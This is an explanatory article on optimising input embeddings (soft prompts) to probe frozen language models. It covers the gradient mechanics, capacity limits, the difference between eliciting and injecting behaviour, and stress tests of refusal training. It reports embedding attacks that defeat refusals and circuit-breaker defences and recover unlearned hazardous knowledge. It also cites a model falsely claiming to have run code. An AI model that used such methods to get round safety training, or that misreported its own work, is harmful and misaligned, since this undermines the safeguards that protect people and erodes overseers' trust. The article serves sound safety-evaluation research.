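# Testing the Safety of Language Models by Optimising Their Input Embeddings

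## How a search over input embeddings works

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. It first replaces each piece of the text with a list of numbers, called a vector, and does all its later arithmetic on these vectors. Anyone who can run the program on their own machine can therefore skip the words, feed in vectors directly, and use calculus to look for vectors that make a chosen output more likely. The model itself stays fixed during the search.

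AI safety researchers use such searches to learn what a trained model will do when given inputs that nobody would think to type. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced the method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* as an efficient way to adapt one large model to many tasks, and safety researchers have kept its mechanics almost unchanged.

### From text to probabilities

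Language models process text as tokens, most of which are common whole words or fragments such as "ing" or "pre". *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) defines a vocabulary as a finite set of tokens, each with an ID number, and the embedding matrix as having one column for each token in the vocabulary. To embed a token, the model looks up the column with that token's number. The model then usually adds a second vector that marks the token's position, and passes the results through a stack of layers, where a mechanism called attention combines the vector at each position with those at earlier positions.

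The model's final matrix, the unembedding matrix, converts the last vector into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. To write a sentence, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

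The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them through many small adjustments that make the training text more probable. A model is called frozen when researchers leave its weights unchanged after training.

The vocabulary is finite, so the lookup can produce only finitely many vectors, yet the layers behind it will process any vector of the right length. A soft prompt is a short sequence of such vectors, found by optimisation, which need not match any real token. The largest model in the experiments of Lester and colleagues, a version of Google's T5, has 11 billion weights and embeddings of 4,096 entries, so that a soft prompt of five vectors comes to 20,480 numbers. A soft prompt or an altered embedding that serves to test a frozen model is an optimised probe. (A linear probe, despite the name, is something else: a classifier trained on a model's internal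 activations.)

### The objective and one step of the search

Every search has a target, the output that it tries to make more likely. Write y for the target, E(x) for the embeddings of an ordinary input x, and P for the trainable vectors. Joined end to end, the vectors and the input are [P; E(x)]. The search looks for the P that minimises

L(P) = −log p(y | [P; E(x)]).

This is the cross-entropy loss for a fixed target. It is zero when the model gives y a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If y has several tokens, the loss is the sum of one such term per token, each computed with the earlier target tokens in the context.

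A single step begins with a forward pass, which sends [P; E(x)] through the frozen model and yields the next-token probabilities. The loss compares these with the target. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers by the chain rule and gives, for each entry of P, the rate at which the loss would change if that entry rose slightly. These rates make up the gradient, ∇L(P). The update moves P a little way against it:

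P ← P − η ∇L(P),

where η is the step size. As Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, explain, the error travels back through the whole network but the update touches only the new vectors. In the 2021 experiments the training of each prompt ran for 30,000 steps.

A toy model with two-entry embeddings is small enough to work through by hand. It accepts four input words, "please" at (1, 0), "now" at (0, 1), "friend" at (−1, 0) and "rain" at (0, −1), and it can produce two output words, "thanks" and the German "danke". Its only layer adds the input vectors to get h = (h₁, h₂). The score is 2h₁ for "thanks" and h₂ for "danke". These rules are the frozen weights. The input is "please", the target is "danke", and a single trainable vector P starts as a copy of the embedding of "now".

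The forward pass gives h = (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), hence a score of 2 for "thanks" and 1 for "danke". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. For the gradient there is a convenient rule: the derivative of this loss with respect to a word's score is the word's probability, less one if the word is the target. That makes 0.73 for "thanks" and 0.27 − 1 = −0.73 for "danke". Each unit of h₁ adds 2 to the score of "thanks", each unit of h₂ adds 1 to the score of "danke", and h moves one for one with P. The gradient is therefore (1.46, −0.73). With a step size of 0.5, the update gives

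P = (0, 1) − 0.5 × (1.46, −0.73) = (−0.73, 1.37).

| | P | Score of "thanks" | Score of "danke" | Probability of "thanks" | Probability of "danke" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 73% | 27% | 1.31 |
| After the step | (−0.73, 1.37) | 0.54 | 1.37 | 30% | 70% | 0.36 |

The new vector is not the embedding of any of the four words. The nearest word is still "now", at a distance of 0.82, but going back to "now" would undo the step and return "danke" to 27%. None of the other words does as well as the new vector. The best of them, "friend", brings "danke" to 50%. A second step moves P to (−1.04, 1.52), farther from every word than before, and raises "danke" to 83%.

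### Choices that define a probe

Probes with the same target can differ in how many inputs they must work for. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an individual probe, optimised for one input, from a universal probe, a single set of vectors that minimises the average loss over N inputs, (1/N) Σ Lᵢ(P). An individual probe is weak evidence about any other input. A researcher can test a universal probe on inputs that were not used in the search to find out whether it generalises.

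The vectors also need a place in the sequence. Lester and colleagues put them before the input, while Schwinn and colleagues put them after the user's instruction. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) notes that they can go anywhere, including the middle. Another option is to alter the embeddings of the existing words instead of adding vectors. Schwinn and colleagues avoided altering the instruction's embeddings because this risks overfitting and worse text. Altering the request's embeddings also makes it unclear which request the output answers.

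Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far a vector could move from its starting point, because they wanted the model's worst case. In the toy model, requiring P to stay within 0.5 of its starting point would cap "danke" at 53%, however long the search ran. An unbounded search gets more out of the model, but it may do so using embeddings that no text produces. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that a model receives only the embeddings of real tokens during training, so its behaviour in the space between them may be jagged. An output that appears only in regions no text reaches is poor evidence about ordinary use, though it can still show what the weights can produce.

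Since each step is small, the starting point matters. According to *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), a search from random numbers explores only a small neighbourhood and easily settles in a local minimum, a point from which every small move makes things worse although better vectors exist elsewhere. The paper's method therefore generates the prompt vectors with a small auxiliary network, which ties their values to one another, and discards the network afterwards. Lester and colleagues compared three simpler starting points: random numbers, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the labels that the model was supposed to output. The labels worked best, though the differences between the options were large only for small models and disappeared at 11 billion weights. Most models also needed more than one prompt vector to do well and gained little beyond twenty, but the largest gave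 strong results with one.

A researcher who cannot backpropagate through the model can instead estimate the gradient by changing P slightly, running the model again and measuring the change in loss. In the toy model, raising the first entry of P by 0.1 raises the loss from 1.31 to 1.46, so the estimated slope is 1.5, close to the exact value of 1.46. However, this method needs one extra run per entry, and five T5 vectors would need 20,480 extra runs for every step. Practical methods therefore sample a limited number of changes and accept a rougher estimate.

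### Why real tokens are harder to search

A prompt made of real tokens avoids the concern about unreachable regions, because somebody could type it, but it is much harder to find. A token cannot be moved gradually towards another token, so there is no direct derivative to follow, as *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) notes. The number of candidates is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt length, or about 10⁹⁴ for 50,000 tokens and twenty positions. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, presents soft prompts as a way to convert this discrete problem into a continuous one.

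An obvious shortcut is to search with free vectors and then round each to the nearest token. In the toy model, rounding undid the whole step. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) cites earlier evidence that it also strongly degrades performance in real models. Patel and colleagues offer a geometric explanation: token embeddings are sparsely scattered in a very large space, so a learned vector will probably be far from all of them, and rounding loses most of what the search found.

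More careful methods use gradients but keep returning to real tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses the gradient at each position to shortlist promising replacements, tries a batch of random swaps from the shortlist, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* keeps a continuous vector alongside its rounded copy, computes the gradient at the copy, and applies it to the continuous vector. This method does not always work. When Patel and colleagues tested it on a small T5 model with yes-or-no reading questions, it reached 38% accuracy, the same as with no prompt, while the best soft prompt reached 62%.

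*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich (Akar, 2026), directly compares optimising tokens with optimising free vectors on a harmless target, making small models answer in German. Akar first built a steering vector, a direction that pushes a model towards German when added to its internal activations. Akar then searched for twenty tokens or twenty free vectors that would produce the same activations from the input, rather than minimising cross-entropy on a target text. Over 30 prompts, at the lower of two steering strengths, Gemma-2-2B answered in German in 53% of cases with the tokens and 97% with the free vectors. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 80% and 93% of cases, respectively. Rounding the free vectors to their nearest tokens produced no German answers.

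At double the strength, however, the free vectors fell to 70% on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 97% for tokens. Many of the outputs were empty, and Akar suspects that the activations had become too extreme for the model to decode. Free vectors fit an objective more closely than tokens can, but this helps only if the objective represents the behaviour well.

The kinds of search also differ in the access they require.

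| What the search varies | What guides it | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Exact gradients | The weights, and a way to insert vectors at the input |
| Vectors | Output probabilities | An interface that accepts vectors and returns probabilities |
| Tokens | Exact gradients | The weights during the search; the finished prompt is plain text |
| Tokens | Outputs | An ordinary text interface, preferably one that returns probabilities |

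Nordby considers the requirements in the first row a safety feature because a company's own staff and approved evaluators can run the search, but customers who can only type text cannot. This protection disappears when anyone may download a model's weights, and Schwinn and colleagues focus on such models.

### Three uses

One use of a search over embeddings is to test safety training. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and the search looks for an input that still makes the model produce the output it was trained to withhold. Schwinn and colleagues report that the search very often finds one in open models.

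The search can also be used to find behaviour or knowledge that ordinary questioning misses. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it had no means of running. The paper's own test prompts did not reveal this behaviour, which only a large automated search over prompts had found. A gradient search needs an example of the behaviour but no guess about its trigger, whereas an auditor who writes prompts by hand can test only the situations that come to mind. However, a search that gets stuck will miss a behaviour that is there, so Nordby's argument that a model built by gradient descent cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts is too strong. In Nordby's paper, training was unstable even on the task of repeating a five-token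 string.

The remaining use is to help explain models. Patel and colleagues hope that a readable soft prompt would reveal something about how a model interprets its task. Some attribution methods also use gradients with respect to embeddings, but they score the parts of an input that the model has already received.

### Elicitation and injection

The toy model contains no information about German or anything else, yet after one step it produced "danke" with a probability of 70%, because the loss included the target and the gradient carried that information into P. This is called injection. The probe supplies the information, so the output doesn't show what the model already contained. Elicitation can produce the same output, but in that case the probe brings out behaviour or knowledge that the model already has.

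The difference hardly mattered to the inventors of prompt tuning. Lester and Constant see it as an advantage that a soft prompt can condense information from thousands or millions of training examples, while a text prompt typically has room for fewer than fifty. Lester and colleagues also found the expected output labels among the tokens nearest to their learned vectors, even when the vectors were initialised randomly, and took this as a sign that the prompt was storing them. An auditor has to worry about a prompt storing the expected output in this way.

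Nordby prefers soft prompts to low-rank adaptation, which trains small additions to a model's weights, because changing the model's internal workings may introduce capabilities that the original lacked. A soft prompt leaves those workings unchanged, but it could still supply the answer, as a written prompt can. How much information a few vectors can carry has to be measured.

Experimenters have some ways to tell whether optimisation elicited a behaviour or taught it. One is to choose a target that does not contain the answer. When Schwinn and colleagues looked for facts that a model had supposedly unlearned, they optimised for the opening "Sure, the answer is", so the fact had to come from somewhere other than the target. Another is to repeat the procedure on a control model believed to lack the behaviour. Kane and colleagues do this with a method that trains a fraction of the weights instead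 of input vectors, building on a formal distinction between eliciting and teaching that Donoway and colleagues drew in 2025. The contrast between the models depended on how many weights were trained. With too few, neither the suspect model nor the control learned the behaviour, and with too many, both did.

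## How much an optimised input can make a frozen model do

The amount of information a soft prompt can inject depends on how much its vectors can hold and how much of that the frozen model can turn into output. Researchers have worked out theoretically what a prompt can and cannot change inside a transformer, the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models. They have also encoded longer and longer texts in a single vector to find the point at which the model can no longer reproduce them.

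### What a prompt changes in an attention layer

At each position in a text, attention outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the positions it can draw on, with weights that add up to one. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) calculates how a trained vector in front of the text changes this average. The paper studies prefix-tuning, which is more powerful than a soft prompt because it puts trainable vectors in front of the text at every layer, not only at the input. Every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so the limits of a prefix also apply to a soft prompt in the same place.

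The trained vector takes some share a of the attention and shrinks all the other weights by a factor of 1 − a. Suppose that a position gave three words the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the prefix takes half the attention, the words keep 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the ratio between them is still 6:3:1. The output at that position changes from t to

t′ = a·v + (1 − a)·t,

where v depends on the prefix and not on the text. A prefix can therefore push the output towards v, but it cannot make the layer attend to the words in a different order of importance. Retraining the weights can.

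The derivation holds for any weights, but only for a single layer with a fixed input. The shift in one layer's output alters the attention in the next, though in a more restricted way than retraining could. The result also may not cover soft prompts placed after the text, where Schwinn and colleagues put theirs.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. One had learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy on the new task, while prefix-tuning gave 0%. Another had learned four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two), with nothing in the input to indicate which one applied. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper network trained the same way, a prefix produced 93% accuracy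 on a task absent from its training, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, but only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs. Too few trainable parameters cannot explain the failure at counting, because in a four-layer model, low-rank adaptation learned to count with 92% accuracy using exactly as many parameters as a prefix that scored 0%.

The paper concludes that prompts can elicit and combine skills but cannot teach new ones. It also contains an exception, so an auditor cannot treat every successful probe as elicitation. It describes a transformer in which one vector can produce any sequence of N tokens. Each entry of the vector encodes one token of the answer, and the fixed weights read the entries out in turn. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the vector (0.2, 0.6) yields token 3 and then token 7. An ordinary token in the same position could select at most ten outputs. A similar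 construction lets one vector fix the reply to every possible one-token input. Both constructions are pure injection, because the network only looks up an answer that the prompt contains, which requires no new attention pattern.

Real models can also produce more distinct continuations from vectors than from their tokens. LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, gives 24,426 different continuations when prompted with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, while an incomplete search over vectors found 46,812 different ten-token continuations.

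### Networks built to follow any prompt

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) extends this construction. It proves that the weights of a single attention head (a layer usually runs several in parallel) can be fixed so that, for any sufficiently smooth function on a hypersphere, the set of vectors of length one, some prefix makes the head approximate that function as closely as desired. Each prefix vector serves as a control point, with one part marking a location on the sphere and another storing the function's value there. An input attends most to the control points nearest to it, so the head outputs an average of the values stored nearby. For functions that turn a sequence of T vectors into another such sequence, T + 2 attention layers are enough.

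The proof guarantees only that a very long prefix is enough. This sufficient length grows as ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the permitted error and m, the dimension of the sphere, is at least 8. With m = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the length by more than 10¹¹³. The authors acknowledge that a better proof might reduce it.

The 2023 and 2024 papers are consistent because they make claims about different networks. The 2024 theorem states that some set of weights exists for which every function has a prefix, while the 2023 limit concerns weights that are already given, for which many functions may have none. The formula for t′ also holds for the universal head. Its weights suppress attention between the input's own positions, so there is no attention pattern among them for a prefix to rearrange. It also has many prefix vectors, so a mixture that varies with the input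 replaces the single v, as different inputs attend to different control points. In the trained prefixes examined in 2023, this mixture hardly varied, because the attention on each prefix position stayed nearly constant whatever the input.

Petrov and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that training on real data would produce the weights their proof requires. They write that it is an open question which functions a prompt can make a given real model compute.

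Some networks are small enough to compare with exact probability theory. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained such networks to predict coin flips, with a new coin of random bias for each sequence. The ideal predictor starts out uncertain about the bias and narrows it down as it sees more flips, and a prompt acts as evidence it has already received. Six soft vectors were enough to make a network an optimal predictor for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and they did better than the best six real tokens. Six soft vectors could not make it optimal for a coin equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%, although training the weights could. Evidence from flips concentrates belief around a single bias, whereas this task requires the predictor to keep two possible biases open and rule out everything in between.

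Soft prompts also made *untrained* transformers with random weights predict coin flips well. This is more awkward for an auditor, because such a network has no skill to elicit. The effect may not extend far beyond simple tasks, since *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had found that a prefix on a randomly initialised GPT-2 barely beat always giving the most common answer. Even there, the prefix had apparently learned from its training data which answer was the most common.

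### A limit for every transformer

No prompt can carry unlimited information. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, prove this for arbitrary weights by counting. Suppose that a prompt of p vectors should make a model reproduce k chosen outputs for k given inputs, each m vectors long. All vectors have a length of at most r, and each has d entries. Within these bounds a transformer has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times as much. Two prompts that lie very close together therefore have practically the same effect. If the outputs need to be right only to within an error ε, there are at most about (3Lr/ε)^(dp) prompts that differ in effect, but at least (r/3ε)^(dmk) lists of outputs that differ noticeably. The lists outnumber the prompts once

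k > C · p/m, with C = log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε).

Beyond this point, the share of output lists that any prompt can reach falls exponentially with k, so the number of pairs a prompt can reliably store grows at most in proportion to its length. The theorem requires ε to be smaller than r/3. Because it measures the share by volume, it does not show which outputs are unreachable, and the outputs that interest an auditor could all be reachable.

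Meyer and colleagues also prove an upper bound on k that holds for prompts of any length. They present this as a formal explanation of why models do worse with long contexts, but the bound is too loose to give that explanation much support. Its leading factor is (2Lr)^d, so for vectors of 4,096 entries, even if 2Lr were only 2, the theorem would not rule out any k below about 10¹²⁰⁰ pairs.

### Cramming a text into one vector

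In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one trainable vector in front of a passage and optimised it to minimise the model's loss on the whole passage. They define the model's decoding capacity as the longest text for which it then predicts more than 99% of the tokens correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, had a decoding capacity of 1,568 tokens of book text, or roughly 1,200 words.

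This figure gives the vector credit for words that the model would have guessed anyway. After "once upon a", it needs no help with "time". Information gain corrects for this by comparing the total cross-entropy of the text, in bits, with and without the vector:

information gain = H(text) − H(text | vector).

H is the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each one. A token with a probability of 1/8 contributes 3 bits, and a vector that raises this probability to 1 gains those 3 bits.

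Random text is another way to separate the vector's contribution from that of the model's knowledge of language. The experimenters strung together words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. Knowing the language barely helps predict the next word in such text, so the sequence has to come from the vector. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced up to 792 tokens.

| Text given to Llama-3.1-8B | Decoding capacity (tokens) | Additional tokens correct because of the vector | Information gain (bits) |
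|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction published after the model's release | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The information gain from one vector is between 4,500 and 4,900 bits whatever the text, and predictable text needs fewer bits per token. Memorised training data cannot explain the result, because the model did as well on new fan fiction as on old books.

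An input vector of this model has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, so it can hold 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. Eight hundred tokens drawn uniformly at random need about 13,600 bits, a fifth of the vector's capacity, and in principle the vector could hold about 3,860 such tokens. The random texts in the experiment contained less than 13,600 bits, because the model's tokeniser splits many dictionary words into several pieces and the first piece makes the rest easier to predict. The measured gain of about 4,500 bits is 7% of the vector's theoretical capacity.

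The number of tokens a model can reproduce grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from sixteen. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) repeated the test with uniformly random tokens and counted only exact reproductions. Again, the length a model could reproduce rose roughly linearly with the number of vectors, consistent with the linear limit of Meyer and colleagues.

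### Exact reproduction and its side effects

In the original cramming experiments, the model received the true preceding tokens before each prediction (teacher forcing). A model writing freely has to continue from its own mistakes. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that the last 1% of errors fell almost entirely on the first two tokens, where a single mistake makes the rest of the text go wrong when the model writes freely. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.1% of tokens right under teacher forcing and 0.4% when writing freely. In another set, accuracy was 99.96% under teacher forcing and averaged 40% in free writing. The spread around that average was so wide that most texts must have been either almost perfect or almost completely wrong.

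Their method optimises the vector until the model reproduces a one-token target exactly, then adds the next token to the target and continues optimising from the vector already found. It stops when optimisation fails to produce an exact match within a fixed number of steps. Llama-3.1-8B reached an average of 1,438 tokens (standard deviation 380) and wrote all of them correctly without help. The correction therefore affects the reliability of the original vectors much more than the estimate of capacity.

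The vectors also make the model worse at other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues placed a crammed vector in front of the passage it encoded and tested the model on HellaSwag, which asks which of four continuations fits a passage. Accuracy fell from 62% to about 41%, where guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions to which the model had to write out its answers, accuracy dropped to nearly zero, although a random vector in the same place did little harm. When they blocked attention to the crammed vector in the first several layers, HellaSwag accuracy recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The vector seems to override the model's normal processing rather than supply the passage in a form the model can use for anything else. An optimised probe could succeed in the same way, so it is worth checking what else the model can still do while the probe is in place.

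Capacity depends on the model as well as on the vector. The same researchers cut the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what remained. From a single vector, the model could reproduce 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight, and 774 with all 36. A control model that is shallower or narrower than the suspect model may therefore fail to produce a behaviour only because it can extract less from the same vector.

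### What a successful probe can prove

A single optimised vector can easily hold a fact, a password or a full paragraph. So if the optimisation target contained the answer, the model's output is no evidence that the model knew it, even when only one vector was optimised. Auditors of unlearning have elicited random strings. A high success rate is not evidence of knowledge either, because optimisation can inject an answer as reliably as it can elicit one.

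Petrov and colleagues infer from their 2023 results that safety training masks undesirable skills instead of removing them, because adversarial prompts succeed even though prompts cannot create new skills. This inference does not extend to facts or fixed passages, which a model can reproduce from a vector without any new attention pattern. It is plausible for behaviour that requires the model to process its input in a particular way, such as sorting, although the evidence comes from very small networks.

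Other inferences still hold. A vector's capacity to store information matters little when the optimisation target leaves out the answer, as it did in Schwinn and colleagues' search for unlearned facts. If a universal probe works on inputs outside its training set, it cannot have stored their answers one by one, though it may still have learned a general rule. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that, for prompts made of real tokens, the number of training examples must grow in proportion to the prompt's length if performance is to carry over to new inputs in general. A soft vector at 16 bits per entry has as many possible settings as a text prompt of about 3,860 tokens, so by the same counting it has ample room to memorise a few dozen examples.

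Text prompts are safer in this respect. Twenty tokens carry at most about 340 bits, and Yu and colleagues prove that for any transformer, no prompt of a given length can reliably produce certain answers that are not much longer than the prompt. If a short text prompt brings out a long and unpredictable answer, most of the information must have come from the model. Comparisons between models also remain informative when their capacities match, and the number of vectors needed to produce a behaviour can serve as a measure.

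A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix-tuning cannot get a model to do a task, the model probably lacks a key skill, but the search may have missed a prompt that works. This is a serious possibility for text prompts, because Yu and colleagues show that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Soft prompts are easier to optimise, but Nordby's unstable training showed that those searches can fail too. A failed search is better evidence that a model lacks a behaviour if the same search, with the same number of steps, has found a comparable behaviour in a model known to have it.

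## Stress tests of refusal training

Stress tests of refusal training measure the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a model gives output that its training should suppress. Researchers usually optimise the embeddings only to produce an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is", so the model itself generates the rest, which may be wrong or made up.

### The 2024 experiments

Schwinn and colleagues tested four open models with 7 billion weights each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard. They used about 520 harmful instructions and optimised both individual and universal probes. They had the model answer repeatedly during each search, and counted an instruction as broken if at least one answer contained no refusal phrase. Individual probes broke every instruction on every model, except that single-vector probes broke 99.4% of them on Vicuna.

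Universal probes found using half of the instructions also worked on the other half, with a success rate close to 100% for all four models. The probes therefore probably act on something the refusals have in common.

Longer searches and more vectors sometimes made results worse, which looks like overfitting. Vectors from the end of a search did worse on new instructions than vectors from earlier in the same search. On Vicuna, the success rate of universal probes fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of vectors grew.

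Anyone who holds a model's weights could also remove its refusals by fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on harmful conversations. On Llama 2, a universal probe optimised on a quarter of the instructions overcame refusals on 93.6% of the rest, compared with 88.8% for fine-tuning. The five-point gap is little evidence that the probe is more effective, because the search for it ran for more steps than the fine-tuning did. The search's advantage in efficiency is clearer, since it reached 88.8% in fewer steps and with less memory.

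### What counts as a success

The result for Llama 2 depended heavily on how many answers counted. Schwinn and colleagues measured a success rate of 68.5% when they scored only the answer at the point where the search first triggered the target opening, and 100% when a success at any point was enough. They call the more generous measure the cumulative success rate. For n requests it is

CU = (1/n) Σ δᵢ,

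where δᵢ is 1 if at least one answer to request i succeeds and 0 otherwise. If each answer succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in m answers is 1 − (1 − q)^m. A model that gives way 10% of the time would score 10% on a single answer and 88% on twenty.

The cumulative rate is useful for estimating whether a persistent person who can recognise a harmful answer could get one. The rate for a single final answer better shows how reliably a particular vector switches off refusals. A cumulative rate also accumulates the judge's mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, then with twenty answers per request, the measured success rate would be 18% for a model that never gives a harmful answer.

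Searching for refusal phrases such as "Sorry" or "I can't assist" is a crude way to judge whether a model has complied, because an answer without one may be nonsense or harmless advice, and a model may use one and then comply anyway. Schwinn and colleagues therefore ran a toxicity classifier on the answers too. Toxicity rose significantly on Llama 2, Llama Guard and Mistral, and on Llama 2, probes with a lower loss produced more toxic answers. The classifier detected explicit language but often missed subtler harm. The answers were no less fluent than the models' normal output, as measured by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct.

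### The circuit-breaker re-evaluation

Zou and colleagues introduced a defence called circuit breakers in 2024. It trains a model so that harmful requests send its internal activations in unrelated directions, which makes the output incoherent. In their own tests, an unconstrained search over input embeddings succeeded on only 15.7% of requests to a protected Mistral model and 9.6% of requests to a protected Llama 3 model.

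Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted these figures because unconstrained continuous attacks in other fields should always succeed. They used the same models and evaluation script but made the search more stable, started it from a more sensible point, and sampled answers throughout.

| Search | Success on protected Mistral | Success on protected Llama 3 |
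|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimisation and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with several answers per request | 100% | 100% |

About half of the increase therefore came from a better search and half from giving each request more chances to succeed. With the original starting point, the models often produced the target opening and then filled the rest of the answer with a repeated character, so the search met its objective without eliciting the behaviour.

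Errors by the judge could have inflated the cumulative rate, so Schwinn and Geisler also read a sample of the answers. Among 20 random answers, the judge had wrongly labelled one as harmful, but other answers to the same request were harmful. Among 20 answers labelled harmless, three were harmful. The sample is small, but it suggests that the judge's errors are unlikely to account for most of the successes.

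The stronger search also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral models without circuit breakers. At this strength the test no longer distinguishes a defended model from an undefended one, though circuit breakers could still make harmful output harder to reach. Schwinn and Geisler recommend the test as a sanity check because, when a defence appears to resist an unconstrained search, researchers should first check for a problem with the search.

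### Comparison with other attacks

Embedding attacks would be more useful if their results could predict which models are vulnerable to text attacks. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used five attacks on the input text and six tampering attacks, their term for attacks that change a model's activations or weights.

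| What the attack changes | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Input text | Greedy Coordinate Gradient; AutoPrompt, which also uses gradients to choose tokens; BEAST, which uses the model's probabilities; PAIR, in which another model proposes and revises prompts; a handwritten prompt |
| Input embeddings | Embedding perturbation |
| Activations at a hidden layer | Latent perturbation |
| Weights | Pruning, which deletes the least important weights; low-rank adaptation on harmless text; low-rank adaptation on relevant text; full fine-tuning on relevant text |

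Most of the evidence concerns unlearning. Che and colleagues used eight methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions from each training run, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They measured how much each attack raised a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Each attack had to work for all the questions at once, which makes it harder to force particular answers.

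Testing with text attacks alone could be very misleading. The circuit-breaker method, applied to unlearning, lowered accuracy from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best text attack raised it to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

Che and colleagues then arranged the gains in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that account for as much of the variation as possible. Three scores accounted for 89% of the variation, so testing a model with a few different attacks gives much information about its resistance to the others. The text attacks gave especially similar results, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97.

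The success rates of attacks on embeddings, attacks on hidden activations, pruning and harmless fine-tuning all correlated with that of the best text attack. Fine-tuning on relevant text came closer to giving an upper bound on the best text attack's success rate. The stronger of the two forms of this fine-tuning did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models.

A tougher test used a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded this attack on 60 models. The correlations were weaker and remained clear only for pruning and harmless fine-tuning. In a separate analysis, adding tampering results to text results improved predictions of the worst text attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors, but did not consistently improve predictions of the average text attack.

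These numbers rest on less independent evidence than 65 independent models would provide, because nearly all of the models are snapshots from eight training runs on the same original model. Che and colleagues therefore use their p-values only as a rough guide.

The evidence on refusal is even more limited. Che and colleagues ran the same attacks on nine existing versions of Llama 3, eight of which were meant to refuse harmful requests. Three components explained 96% of the variation, which is less striking given that nine models can vary along at most eight dimensions. Fine-tuning again did at least as well as the best text attack on all but one model, which its developer had trained to comply with everything. Tampering success showed no clear correlation with the success of the five text attacks, but it did correlate with that of Cascade, a private attack that works over several turns of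 conversation. Cascade was often stronger than tampering.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared nine tampering attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. Eight fine-tune the weights, and the other is the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues. For each model and attack, Hossain's team tried 40 configurations and chose the most harmful result in which the model retained at least nine-tenths of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness, so a vague answer scored low even without a refusal.

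Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack, a form of fine-tuning on harmful examples, averaged 0.84. The embedding attack had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, whereas in the 2024 experiments a universal probe had slightly outperformed fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning attacks more thoroughly, scored answers more strictly and used newer models, and any of these differences could explain the reversal.

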